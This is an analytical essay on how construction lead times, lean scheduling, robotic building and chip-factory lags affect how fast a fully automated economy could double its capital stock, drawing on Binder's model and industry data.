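Shortening a build requires shortening its critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. In a made-up example, workers spend four weeks on a plant's foundations. One crew then spends eight weeks on the building, and then another spends six weeks installing machines. Meanwhile, electricians spend twelve weeks on a substation. Commissioning takes two weeks once the machines and the substation are both ready, so the whole build takes 20 weeks.

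Suppose the building crew spends four of its eight weeks waiting for deliveries, and the electricians spend six of their twelve weeks waiting. The table shows what happens if better deliveries remove these waits.

| Idle time removed | Building and machines | Substation | Whole build |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 weeks | 12 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Electricians' 6 weeks | 14 weeks | 6 weeks | 20 weeks |
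| Building crew's 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Both | 10 weeks | 6 weeks | 16 weeks |

The electricians spend the most time waiting, but removing only their waits does not shorten the build, because the substation is already due two weeks before it is needed. Removing only the building crew's four idle weeks saves two weeks, because the substation then finishes last. Removing all ten idle weeks shortens the build by four.

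Idle workers do not necessarily delay a task, even a critical one. If eight people can keep a crane busy and the contractor sends ten, a work-sampling study would record 20% waste, but sending two home would not put the frame up any sooner. Conversely, the project cannot continue while a foundation hardens, even though the site can be empty and no paid time is being wasted.

Wasted labour and wasted calendar time also affect different terms in the growth equation. Idle crews lengthen a plant's payback time by raising its cost, while delays on the critical path keep capital tied up for longer and so lengthen the construction lag. Even halving the construction time of large factories would shorten the doubling time in Binder's model only from about 15 months to 13.

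### How variable work slows the whole line

Delays spread when one trade needs another to finish first. *Parade Game* (Tommelein, Riley and Howell, 1998) uses a simple game to show how. Five trades work through a project in sequence, as plumbers, electricians and plasterers might work through a building. Each must complete 100 units of work, and can only work on units that the trade before it has finished.

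If every trade completes exactly five units a week, each needs 20 weeks to finish its 100 units. The last trade starts after four weeks, so the project takes 24 weeks. If each trade instead has an equal chance each week of being able to complete three units or seven, its average capacity is still five, but the project takes longer.

Suppose the first trade completes three units one week and seven the next. The second trade, working a week behind, could do seven units in its first week, but only three are ready. In its second week seven are ready, but it can do only three. It completes six units in two weeks, although both trades had an average capacity of five a week, because it had too little work in its first week to use the extra capacity that would have offset its slow second week.

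*Inventory-Time Buffers vs. Capacity Buffers Tradeoff in Project Production Systems* (2026) reports 2,500 simulated runs for each version of the game. With steady work, the five trades spend a combined 100 weeks on site. This rises to 107.8 weeks if weekly capacity is four or six units, and to 115.3 if it is three or seven. In the last case, the average trade is on site for about 23 weeks. Each trade starts one week after the one before and finishes at least one week after it, so the final trade must stay at least as long as the average. The project therefore takes at least 27 weeks on average, compared with 24 with steady work. A critical-path schedule with average task times would still show 24 weeks, and Tommelein and colleagues criticize the method for leaving out reliability.

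One remedy is to let work pile up before the next trade arrives. If each trade starts three weeks after the previous one, instead of one week, it seldom runs out of work, and the trades' combined time on site falls from 115.3 weeks to 104.8. This removes about two-thirds of the extra labour time. But the last trade now starts after twelve weeks, so the project takes at least 32 weeks. This schedule is slower and ties up more capital in half-finished work.

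*The Impact of Activity Sequencing on Reducing Variability* finds the same conflict in a different simulation, which arranges 100 tasks in 98 ways, with progressively more of them running in parallel. Running more tasks in parallel increases waste but shortens the project.

A builder in a hurry can instead pay for spare capacity, so that a trade can catch up after a bad week. The site of Heathrow's Terminal 5 in London had room for only one day's materials, and the suppliers of steel reinforcement kept enough spare capacity to make it on demand. According to the project's figures, this steel was the most expensive per ton to fabricate but the cheapest per ton once installed. An industry that doubles every year or so would have even more reason to keep spare builders and workshops.

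The game leaves out most of what a site manager can do about a bad week, such as moving a crew to another floor, so its percentages don't carry over to real projects. Some evidence from real sites does support the mechanism. Rathnayake, Murguia and Middleton (2024) studied 33 crews in 138 locations. Of the measures they examined, delays in handing work from one crew to the next and stoppages between locations had the strongest association with productivity. These correlations concern output per worker and don't show how much sooner a project would have finished with fewer delays.

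### What trackers and site video add

Trackers can follow workers for weeks without an observer. *Real-time resource tracking for analyzing value-adding time in construction* (2019) tested Bluetooth devices on three projects and found them usable if the analysis allowed for gaps in coverage and errors in location. Aalto University's *How data reveals construction process waste* reports that workers on seven sites were at their place of work for only about 30% of their hours.

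Location data from a tracker doesn't show whether somebody is working. A plumber cutting pipe in a corridor would be recorded as away from the place of installation, while one looking at a phone beside an open wall would be recorded as present. In *Value-Adding Index*, Görsch, Jianyu and Seppänen (2022) found that longer uninterrupted stays were associated with a larger share of direct work, although their sample was small.

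Data on empty work areas are more relevant to the schedule, because no construction is happening in them. Crews use only 46% of a project's work areas in a given week, and only 10% on projects of more than a million square feet, according to Construction Briefing's *New report reveals real extent of construction’s lack of efficiency*. Almost 11% of subcontractors' visits end with the work incomplete. The figures come from Buildots, which sells construction-monitoring technology and so has an interest in finding inefficiency.

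An area can be empty without being delayed, for example because concrete is drying there or the next task is not due for months. Occupying every area of a very large site would take several times as many workers, so the 10% figure is better evidence of how many extra crews would fit than of how much time the present crews waste. Workers are scarce today but would not be under full automation, so adding crews could save more time than eliminating idle hours, as long as the extra crews did not all need the same crane.

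### Have lean methods shortened builds?

The lean method with the most direct effect on a schedule is takt planning. Planners divide a building into zones and give every trade the same fixed time in each zone, after which all the trades move on together. The time saved comes mainly from having more trades at work at once. If *k* trades each need *W* weeks for the whole building, and planners divide it into *n* equal zones, the work takes

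(*n* + *k* − 1) × *W*/*n* weeks

Five trades that need four weeks each take 20 weeks if each waits for the one before to finish the whole building. If the building is divided into four zones, and each trade starts on a zone as soon as the previous trade finishes it, the work takes eight weeks. With twenty zones, at one working day per zone for each trade, it takes just under five weeks. Each trade works for four weeks in all three cases.

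The formula assumes that every trade finishes every zone on time. Smaller zones leave less room for error, because a trade that falls a day behind stops the one after it almost immediately. *Implementation of Daily Takt in Construction* describes this problem at a Norwegian housing project that switched from weekly to daily moves. After the switch, the project had less flexibility and was harder to coordinate, and it struggled with cramped space, poor workload estimates and understaffed subcontractors. *A Comparison of Takt Time and LBMS Planning Methods* adds that planners accept some loss of capacity from the start in trades that work faster than the slowest one.

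The largest measured gain comes from refitting cruise ship cabins. *Takt Time Planning in Cruise Ship Cabin Refurbishment* (Heinonen and Seppänen, 2016) reports that project time fell by 73% while productivity rose to 3.8 times its earlier level. That rise could account for the whole reduction, since the same crew would need only 26% of the time. Labour waste and schedule time therefore seem to have fallen together. But the crews were refitting many small, similar cabins rather than building a ship.

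Exterior cladding at a healthcare building in Sacramento, California, took five and a half months with takt planning, compared with 11 months planned under a traditional schedule. This is closer to factory construction, but the baseline is a plan rather than a similar building's actual time. The saving also applies only to the cladding, and whether the building could open sooner depends on what other work remained.

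Frandson and Tommelein (2016), in *Takt Time Planning of Interiors on a Pre-cast Hospital Project*, conclude that takt planning can improve schedules by using smaller batches of work and helping planners understand the work better. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from one project, where one of the researchers worked throughout. A researcher's close attention might improve a schedule under any method. Successful projects are also more likely to be published, and Heinonen and Seppänen noted that very few empirical results existed.

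These cases make it plausible that builders could halve the time for repetitive work such as cladding and interiors. They are weak evidence about a steelworks or a chemical plant, where builders may spend much of the schedule on a few large pieces of equipment that planners cannot divide into zones.

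## Judge how far automation could shorten a build

Lean methods remove waiting, and automation could also speed up the work itself. Robots could build through the night, and industry could make as many as a site has room for. Builders already save time by working longer hours, adding crews, prefabricating parts, speeding up design and coordination, and installing equipment before they finish the building. Automation would extend all of these methods, but concrete would still need time to harden.

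### Continuous shifts

A 40-hour week uses only 24% of the hours in a week, so a crew that kept up its pace day and night would get 4.2 times as much done. Human crews gain far less from long hours because they get tired. *Scheduled Overtime and Labor Productivity*, which analyses 121 weeks of data from four industrial projects, puts the loss of efficiency at 10–15% in 50- and 60-hour weeks. At a 15% loss, 60 hours achieve as much as 51 normal ones. For an 84-hour week, the National Academy of Construction's *Factors Affecting Productivity* lists penalty factors of 1.21 to 1.53. At the highest factor, a crew gets only 37% more done in 84 hours than in a normal 40-hour week.

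A second crew avoids much of this fatigue. *Impact of shift work on labor productivity for labor intensive contractor* (Hanna, Chang and colleagues, 2008) estimates that the effect of shift work on productivity ranges from a 17% loss to an 11% gain, depending on how much of it a project uses. Night work is harder to make useful. Contractors and unions surveyed for the Construction Industry Institute's *Effectiveness of Innovative Crew Scheduling* agreed that every schedule they rated except a third shift helped to shorten projects.

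Robots would not need sleep, and one could hand its work to another with a complete record of what it had done. Suppliers and inspectors would also have to work at night, which full automation would allow.

Continuous work would also run into delays that now pass during nights and weekends. Concrete poured on Friday afternoon can harden until Monday without a 40-hour crew losing any working time. A crew that never stops would have to wait for it or find something else to do.

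### More crews at once

Extra crews help until they get in each other's way. *The Stacking of Trades* (Hanna, 2004) used data from electrical contractors to relate efficiency to floor space. Workers lost no efficiency with 191 square feet each, but lost 50% with 90 square feet. If the loss rises evenly between those points, doubling the number of workers in a space that gave each 191 square feet gets only about 5% more done. These figures are a rough guide, since *Fundamental principles for avoiding congested work areas* (Thomas, Riley and Sinha) notes that few data exist on how much congestion reduces productivity.

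A robot might need less room than an electrician with a ladder, but an excavator needs more. Large sites often have empty areas where more crews could work, but the order of tasks limits how many can be useful, since a roof, for example, can't go on until the columns are up.

Vernon's *Rapid Construction Techniques* describes an extreme case, a competition in which workers built a standard house in under three hours without prefabrication. Professionals from every trade had planned it for months, and many of the workers waited idle until they were needed for a few minutes. Vernon puts the labour in an ordinary house at 1,500 to 5,000 hours and argues that 100 versatile robots could build most houses in a day. Working around the clock, 100 robots would supply 2,400 hours of labour a day, so a house that needs 5,000 hours would take about two days.

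At Hanna's uncrowded density, a 2,000-square-foot house has room for only about ten workers. The competition shows that careful planning can overcome this limit, at least once. Vernon adds that building in parallel requires more precision, because crews have to trust that separately made parts will match, while a carpenter working in sequence can cut each piece to fit the last one. For this reason Vernon doubts that three-hour houses would ever be economical, even with robots.

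### The rising cost of haste

*Schedule Compression Effects on Labor Productivity* (Hanna, 2004) estimates how much labor productivity American sheet-metal contractors lose when they hurry, and applies the resulting formulas to three real projects. The losses cover only the period in which the contractor was using each method of speeding up the work.

| Method | Amount used | Productivity loss | Main causes | Would robots avoid them? |
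|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime | 18% of estimated hours | 13% | Fatigue | Yes |
| Larger crews | Peak crew 2.2 times the average | 15% | Crowding, thin supervision, shortages of tools and materials, new workers learning the job | Partly, but crowding would remain |
| Second shift | 20% of budgeted hours | 8% | Poor sleep, handovers, absent managers | Mostly |

Robots would therefore make it cheaper to build quickly, but each further cut in build time would still cost more than the last. A builder would first run machines at night and in empty areas of the site, then put more machines in each area, though each machine would get less done. To save a few more days, the builder might need a second crane or faster-setting concrete. This spending would raise the price of the plant and so lengthen its payback time.

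### Prefabrication, coordination and overlap

Prefabrication moves work to a factory, where it can continue while the foundations harden, and reduces crowding on the site. At Tesla's plant near Berlin, thousands of roof and wall elements arrived by train, ready to install, according to The B1M's *How Tesla Builds Its Factories So Quickly*. But someone still has to make the panels, and panels stored for months tie up capital just as a half-finished wall does.

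Prefabrication also requires a settled design. McKinsey's *How AI is reshaping the future of the AEC industry* gives the example of pipe sections that no longer fit because an engineer made a late change. Vernon expects cheap robot labour to bring work back to the site, because robots supplied with cement, steel bars and plain pipe could adapt to such changes as they built. An industry that copies its own plants would have fewer late changes, which favours prefabrication.

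Faster design and coordination would shorten some of the waits. In McKinsey's example, AI agents respond to a piping problem by comparing a photo of the pipes with the drawings and the schedule, then propose a solution within hours instead of days. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written by an engineer, suggests that AI could do engineering work in a chip factory 100 to 1,000 times faster. But most design happens before ground-breaking, when little capital is tied up, so speeding it up hardly affects the construction lag unless a crew or a machine is waiting for it. McKinsey also expects the speed of field work to limit the gains until AI runs much of the site.

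Overlapping construction and installation lets machines go into one hall while builders are still putting up the next. Suppose a building takes 12 months, installing its machines takes six and testing takes two, for a total of 20 months. If installers can start in the first halls after eight months, the plant opens after 16. This shortens the lag for structures by four months but not the lag for equipment, because installation still begins eight months before the plant opens. Overlap is limited because most machines need a floor and a roof before they can go in.

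### What remains slow

Some steps depend on chemistry, heat or trial runs, and extra workers do little to speed them up:

- Curing: concrete gains strength through a chemical reaction that takes days to weeks.
- Heating: a new furnace lining has to warm up slowly, or trapped steam can crack it.
- Drying: floors and coatings have to lose moisture before the next layer goes on.
- Testing: pipes, wiring and controls have to work together, and each repair means another test.
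- Start-up: operators adjust the process by making trial batches, each of which takes time.

Builders can work around some of these delays. A factory can cure concrete panels before the site needs them, and installers can work in another hall while a floor dries. Start-up is harder to work around because it comes last, when no other work remains.

### Binder's assumptions about automated building

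In the third part of his series, Binder sets construction lags for a fully automated economy. He removes all regulatory and administrative time and cuts each physical duration to the fastest anyone has demonstrated, assuming extensive prefabrication and robot crews that work nonstop. He makes commissioning about three times faster for industries with a long start-up, such as metals, chemicals and chips, but leaves the curing time of concrete products unchanged, at two weeks for precast parts. These assumptions come from an appendix that Binder says was written with heavy AI help and is less polished than the main text.

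Most permits come before ground-breaking, so removing the time they take would not shorten the build itself. Inspections during construction do add to build time, but a robot could reduce the delay by recording its own work for an inspector to check immediately.

Making commissioning three times faster is a stronger assumption. Suppose engineers tune a new chip factory in four rounds, each with 90 days to process a batch of wafers and 30 days to analyse the results. Instant analysis would cut the total from 480 days to 360, only a quarter less. A threefold speedup, to 160 days, would also require fewer rounds or faster processing. Better analysis might reduce the number of rounds, since AI could find good settings and trace defects to their causes more quickly. Binder also assumes that most production cycles, including those for chips, become three times faster. This is plausible only if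 wafers now spend most of their 90 days waiting between machines.

### Can every project match the fastest?

Most projects take longer than the record partly because good managers and crews are scarce. Automation would remove that constraint, since an industry could copy the software that ran its best site to every other site. Build times would still vary with the ground, because a plant on soft soil needs deeper foundations than one on rock, and with luck, such as a dry winter or a year without a late delivery.

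Projects also cannot all go first in their suppliers' queues unless the suppliers keep enough spare capacity to serve everyone promptly. Spare capacity would shorten the lag but lengthen the payback time, because idle capital produces nothing. Some plants would therefore take longer than the record even with perfect management, so an estimate that gives every plant the record time is too optimistic.

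The records also include some of the savings that people expect from robots. Crews at Tesla's Shanghai factory worked day and night, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 buildout hits overdrive as China's workforce mobilizes 24/7*, so multiplying the Shanghai pace by 4.2 for continuous shifts would count the night work twice. Tesla's builders also use prefabricated parts and start one activity before finishing the previous one, according to The B1M.

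*The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that round-the-clock robot crews and better logistics could cut the best build time from about six months to as little as three. This suggestion has a milder version of the same problem. The six-month figure comes from the Shanghai build, which already had round-the-clock crews, so any saving has to come from faster work or better logistics.

### Construction robots in late 2026

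Construction robots have recently started to do paid work without an operator. For years, the most successful were small machines for repetitive tasks (Thibault, 2026, *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*). In August 2026, the San Francisco company Bedrock Robotics put excavators with empty cabs to work on customers' sites (Obando, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*). The Robot Report lists the first projects as a water treatment plant in Nevada, a multi-million-cubic-yard earthworks site in Texas and a civil project of 1.2 million cubic yards. In October, Bedrock raised another $600 million (Dina, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers*).

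People still do much of the work around these machines. A site manager sets the initial plan, and crews organize access and vehicle movements (Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service*, 2026). One customer has yet to test the system on trenches, which require more exact digging than open ground. On a 130-acre factory site, Bedrock's excavators moved more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth and rock and loaded it into human-driven trucks (ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*). That volume shows that the machines can do useful work on a real site, but not how quickly they work.

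In two studies, autonomous excavators were slower or less reliable than human operators. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), an autonomous excavator took about 230 seconds to clear an obstacle, compared with about 100 seconds for human experts. Most of the difference came from digging, where the experts made more and shorter movements. In 40 trials for *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025), an autonomous machine succeeded in removing boulders 70% of the time, compared with 83% for a human operator. With small rocks in hard soil, the machine succeeded 50% of the time and the operator 80%.

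Even the slower machine could shorten a project by working around the clock. At 100/230 of human speed, an excavator that ran all 168 hours of the week would do as much as an expert does in 73 hours, or 1.8 times a normal working week. To do three times a normal week's work, it would have to reach about 70% of human speed. These figures allow no time for refuelling or repairs.

General-purpose robots are less established in construction. Binder reports that robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. He argues that control has held robots back more than hardware has, since industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than people for decades. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, which shows that machines can do delicate work under skilled control. McKinsey thinks that large-scale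 use of robots, including humanoids, for moving heavy materials, welding and plumbing on construction sites is potentially a decade away. That timing affects when fast building could begin, but not how fast a fully automated industry could build.

### A 24-month build, shortened

A hypothetical plant takes 24 months to build. Three of those months go to curing, testing and other steps that nobody can shorten. Half of the other 21 months is waiting and rework, which the builder eliminates, leaving 10.5 months of useful work. Robots then do this work three times faster, in 3.5 months. With the three fixed months, the build takes 6.5 months.

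The table shows the effect on growth when working capital yields *a* = 0.8 of its own value per year and the average lag is half the build time.

| Stage | Build time | Average lag | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 24 months | 12 months | 1.41 years |
| No waiting or rework | 13.5 months | 6.75 months | 1.20 years |
| Remaining work three times faster | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | 1.04 years |
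| Only the fixed steps left | 3 months | 1.5 months | 0.95 years |
| Instant construction | 0 | 0 | 0.87 years |

The build time falls by 73%, but the doubling time falls by only 26%. Payback is now the main limit, since a plant takes 15 months to produce output equal to its own value, while its capital is tied up for little more than three months before production starts.

These results depend on when the fixed steps occur. If all three months are start-up testing at the end, every unit of capital has to wait through them, and the doubling time falls from 1.47 years to 1.11. The extra capital needed to build faster matters more. If spare capacity and extra equipment raised the capital needed for the same output by a fifth, *a* would drop to 0.67 and the doubling time would be 1.21 years, which cancels nearly half the gain from faster building.

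The example multiplies the two savings, which is correct only if they don't overlap. They would overlap if the figure for faster work came from comparing record builds with average ones, since record builds are fast partly because their crews wait less. If the threefold speedup already includes all the time saved by removing waiting, the 21 months shrink to seven rather than 3.5, and the build takes ten months. The doubling time is then 1.12 years instead of 1.04, a difference of only one month.

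## Combine sectors with different lead times

A battery plant can open within a year of ground-breaking, while a leading-edge chip factory takes several years. Even if every industry needs chips, the economy can double in less time than it takes to build a chip factory, provided that builders start enough chip factories early enough. Starting early ties up capital in unfinished plants, and the amount tied up rises steeply with the growth rate.

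### The cost of an early start

Suppose an economy grows at 0.7 per year, doubling about once a year. Two years ago it was a quarter of its present size. If a plant starts production now, two years after its builders paid for it, and its cost equals 1% of today's output, it took up 4% of output at the time of payment. In general, a lag *L* multiplies the effective cost of capital by exp(*gL*), the same factor that appears in the growth equation.

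| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | 6-month lag | 1-year lag | 2-year lag | 3-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 24 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 8 months | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 months | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | 403 |

At a growth rate of 2 per year, a two-year lag makes a plant 55 times as expensive as it would be with no lag. For every working plant of this kind, its owners have another 54 plants' worth of capital tied up in construction.

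These factors are still too low for long projects, because the half-of-build-time rule understates the cost of early spending. If builders spend evenly over four years, the average lag is two years, but the true factor is 5.5 at a growth rate of 0.7 per year and about 370 at a growth rate of 2 per year.

A very expensive sector can still be a small burden if the economy needs little of it. Let a share *w* of working capital have a two-year lag, and let the rest have a lag of six months. The growth rate then satisfies

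*g* × [(1 − *w*) exp(0.5*g*) + *w* exp(2*g*)] = *a*

The table gives the resulting doubling times for an economy with present methods, where payback takes about 15 months, and for a much more productive one.

| Share of capital with a two-year lag | Payback time of 15 months | Payback time of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 months | 4.9 months |
| 2% | 14.3 months | 5.4 months |
| 5% | 14.7 months | 5.8 months |
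| 20% | 16.4 months | 7.2 months |
| All | 22.1 months | 10.4 months |

The plants that take longest to build never determine the doubling time alone, but they affect it more as everything else speeds up. With present methods, a slow sector with 5% of working capital has 11% of all capital, counting unfinished plants, and adds about three weeks to the doubling time. In the more productive economy, the same sector has 31% of all capital and lengthens the doubling time by a fifth.

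### A lag for every industry

Binder's first calculation with lags used one for structures and one for equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* uses a separate lag for each kind of good and each industry. Part of the delay depends on the good, such as the time to put up a factory building, and part depends on the industry that uses it, such as the time to commission a smelter. These delays add up, so their cost factors multiply. At a growth rate of 0.7, six months of building and six months of commissioning each raise the cost of capital by a factor of 1.42, so together they about double it.

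Materials wait as well, first in transit and then on the production line. Binder's starting estimates, before any speedup from automation, include these:

| Delay | Estimates |
|---|---|
| Making equipment | 3 months for a power transformer, 9–12 months for an airframe, 12 months for a ship's hull |
| Commissioning | None in most industries; 19 have a delay, including metals, mining, refining, chemicals, cement and chips |
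| Production cycle | A day or less in oil refining, 3 days for steel, 1–3 weeks in most manufacturing, 90 days for advanced chips |

The equipment figures exclude time spent waiting in suppliers' queues. Buyers wait years for a large transformer that takes only about three months to build. Replacements for worn-out capital have the same delays as new capital.

Binder gets a growth rate of 0.68 per year, a doubling time of 12 months, by assuming shorter delays for automated building and plants that run round the clock, and by including the cost of robots and computing. Without lags, the rate was 0.79. Binder compares the 0.68 with 0.63 from the two-lag model, using lags of six months for structures and 1.2 months for equipment, although the table in *Part 1* gives 0.66 for those lags. Compared with either figure, giving every sector its own lag changes the growth rate very little.

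Factories, offices and other nonresidential structures cause most of the slowdown. They account for about 36% of the economy's capital requirements in the calculation. Ships and aircraft take longer to make than most equipment, but an economy that reinvests everything needs relatively few of them.

The result depends on some generous assumptions. Binder assumes the threefold speedups in commissioning and chip production, and gives robots and computing services no lag of their own, although the chips inside data centers still come from an industry with long delays. Even if chip makers could not shorten their delays at all, the effect at this growth rate would be small as long as chip factories remained a small share of capital.

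### How long a chip factory's capital waits

*Three types of intelligence explosion* identifies chip production as the part of AI development with the longest time lags, because it requires new factories. But the lag in the growth equation is much shorter than the four to five years from plan to production, because permits and preparation tie up little capital and most of the cost is in machines, which arrive late in the project.

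Suppose a chip plant takes two and a half years to build. The building and its services account for 30% of the cost, spent evenly over construction. The machines account for the other 70% and arrive six months before the plant opens. Output then climbs evenly from zero to full over 18 months. On average, the money is spent about nine months before the plant opens, and the slow climb in output adds the equivalent of another nine, so the lag is about 18 months. This lag makes chip-making capital nearly three times as expensive as it would be with no lag at a growth rate of 0.7 per year, and at least twenty times as expensive at a rate of 2 per year.

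Getting more chips from each plant can offset part of this. If each plant produces twice as much, the economy needs half as many plants, which has the same effect on growth as cutting the lag by one doubling time. In an economy that doubles every year, doubling a chip factory's output has the same effect as opening it a year sooner. Owners already do some of this by upgrading old machines. ASML, which makes lithography machines, earned €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrades in the third quarter of 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). These upgrades produce more chips only if the rest of the factory keeps pace.

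### Why computing takes longer to expand at larger scales

Epoch AI argues that lead times will slow the growth of AI companies' computing capacity. A small buyer can use what already exists, but a large one has to wait for somebody to build more.

| Size of a lab's investment in computing | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
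| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data center and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Re-equip an existing chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

From these estimates, Epoch AI infers that each tenfold increase in computing lengthens the lead time by about a year, though another passage in the same analysis implies eight months. OpenAI had a stock of computing worth more than $15 billion, which was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

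Lead times slow growth through investors' caution as well as through construction itself. Scaling up a thousandfold in one step could waste a huge amount of money, so investors would rather grow tenfold, see what the new computing earns, and then decide whether to continue. A longer lead time delays each decision, and the delays add up.

An industry growing at its maximum rate would start new plants without waiting for results from earlier ones, so long lead times would not force it to pause. The year-per-tenfold rule also describes a buyer outgrowing existing suppliers. Once a buyer needs new chip factories, a further tenfold increase means building more factories at once, which need not take longer if the makers of chipmaking equipment have grown too.

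Epoch AI says that heavy spending could shorten lead times and that automation could shorten them further, but it considers the effect of automation very speculative. Its forecast covers AI companies over the next several years, not a fully automated economy.

### An engineer's case for slow chip growth

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that if AI could suddenly do all office work at ten times human speed, the growth rate of chip production would rise by only 20–30% over the next two to three years. Growth would go from 7% a year to about 9%, or from 14% to at most 18% for the most advanced chips. The author, an engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung chip factory in the United States, says the estimate is ultimately a guess.

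One reason is *yield*, the share of chips that work. A chip goes through thousands of steps, and a changed setting in step 50 can cause defects in step 350. Engineers don't understand these interactions well enough to simulate them, so they have to run real wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, then find the defects, adjust the settings and repeat. A run can take months, and some faults appear only at full production volume. Reaching a good yield with a new leading-edge process has usually taken one to two years. Instant analysis would save only part of that time.

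This argument is stronger for new kinds of chips than for more of the same chips. Estimates of the doubling time with present methods hold technology fixed, so a second factory could start with the settings that worked in the first. It would still need some tuning, because two machines of the same model never behave identically, but it should not have to repeat the whole search for settings.

The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little, because leading-edge factories already run automatically except for maintenance and repairs. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could also cause enormous losses, so owners would test it for months first. He does not think a shortage of technicians is a lasting obstacle either, since entry-level training takes only eight to ten weeks.

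But his case against robots mainly concerns the chip factory. He also names lithography machines as a constraint, and people still do much of the work of making and assembling them. Full automation would let ASML and its suppliers build more factories and staff them with robots. The question is then how fast the suppliers could grow.

### How many lithography machines ASML makes

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes and which cost about $300 million each. The engineer's post gives ASML's output as about 65 per *quarter* in some places and about 65 per *year* in others. Per year is the correct unit, since ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists 48 EUV systems sold that year, up from 44 in 2024.

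Output has since grown quickly. Of the 48 machines, 44 were of the standard type, and ASML (2026) puts its capacity for that type at around 65 in 2026. It plans to add 30% for 2027 and is considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 and then 110. Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* reports that customers have booked nearly all of the EUV capacity through 2027. Nordqvist reports that in October ASML said even its planned capacity would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking for ways to expand further.

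The engineer wrote that he would change his mind if AI helped ASML raise output from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, and the present plan falls well short of that. But machine output growing by 30% a year would double in 2.6 years, while the engineer's highest growth rate for advanced chips, 18% a year, implies a doubling time of more than four years. The comparison is inexact because new machines add to a large existing stock, so chip capacity at first grows more slowly than machine output. If machine output kept growing by 30% a year, though, the stock would eventually grow at the same rate.

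ASML is not expanding as fast as it could afford to. In 2025, according to ASML, it spent €1.6 billion on property, plant and equipment, less than in 2024, and returned €8.5 billion to shareholders. It has good commercial reasons to be cautious, since a machine maker has to commit money long before delivery and its customers' forecasts may change. That caution limits the growth to forecast for the next few years, but it has little bearing on a minimum doubling time, which assumes that every supplier reinvests everything.

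Money alone would not immediately produce more machines, because ASML's specialised suppliers of parts such as precision optics would also have to expand. Still, the possible investment is large. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that one year of revenue at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, nearly matched 25 years of combined research and capital spending by the five largest makers of chip equipment.

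### Can more spending make up for a long lead time?

Binder, writing as djbinder in the exchange under *Part 1*, claimed that a larger chip sector can make up for long lead times. This is correct for steady growth, but investment in the sector would have to be larger by a factor of exp(*gL*). Suppose chip factories made up 2% of working capital and had a two-year lag. According to the earlier table, the lag would add about nine days to the doubling time with present methods. Even if they made up 20%, the economy would double in less than a year and a half.

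The reader who had raised the problem suggested that chips might hold back growth after the fourth doubling, even if they did not during the first. A late shortage is plausible when growth starts from today's capital stock, because industry could at first take chips that would otherwise have gone into phones and personal computers. After four doublings, it would need sixteen times as many chips for its own use, and most would have to come from factories ordered years earlier. If the owners had waited for a shortage before ordering, spending more money could not make up for the delay. Even so, the reader thought chips were unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial expansion.

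Another commenter asked whether the problem concerned all chips or only the most advanced ones. Older chips don't require EUV machines and may be easier to make in larger numbers. ASML sold 279 older deep ultraviolet machines in 2025, down from 374 in 2024, so it has recently made many more than it does now. Motor controllers and sensors can use older chips. AI could too, but it would need more chips and electricity to do the same work.

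How many advanced chips the economy needs depends mostly on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, made one to two million H100 chips in 2024. Under Binder's central assumption, a server with eight of these chips replaces 130 workers, so a single year's production could replace 16 to 33 million people. If replacing a worker took a thousand times as much computing, the same chips would replace only 16,000 to 33,000. Chip factories would then be a large part of the capital stock instead of a small one, and their long lead time would slow the growth of the whole economy.

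## Redesign production for faster copying

Doubling-time estimates of about a year assume that automated industry would copy today's factories. The owners of those factories could borrow at about 5% a year but had to pay high wages, so they bought durable, labour-saving machines. They also built offices and washrooms for their remaining workers. In an economy that doubles every year, capital is scarce and machine labour is cheap, and Binder argues that today's methods would suit it badly.

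*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* works out how much faster growth could be with other methods, all of which exist now or existed in the past. It starts from the growth rate of 0.68 per year calculated with a separate lag for each industry and fast automated building.

### Factories without people

A mining company buys lunches for its crews, rents offices for its managers and runs a payroll system. The input-output tables include all of this in the cost of ore, though an automated mine would need none of it. Binder goes through the tables line by line and removes whatever serves only workers, including all offices and shops. Binder keeps factory buildings and vehicles but cuts their cost by 10%, because they would no longer need bathrooms, parking or driver's cabs.

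These cuts raise the growth rate to 0.88 per year and shorten the doubling time from 12 months to about nine and a half. Offices account for the largest savings, whether firms own or rent them. Binder is more confident in this change than in any of the others, with good reason, since eliminating offices requires no new technology. But the 10% and the share of legal, accounting and consulting work that would disappear are both rough estimates. An automated firm would still have to audit its accounts and decide what to build.

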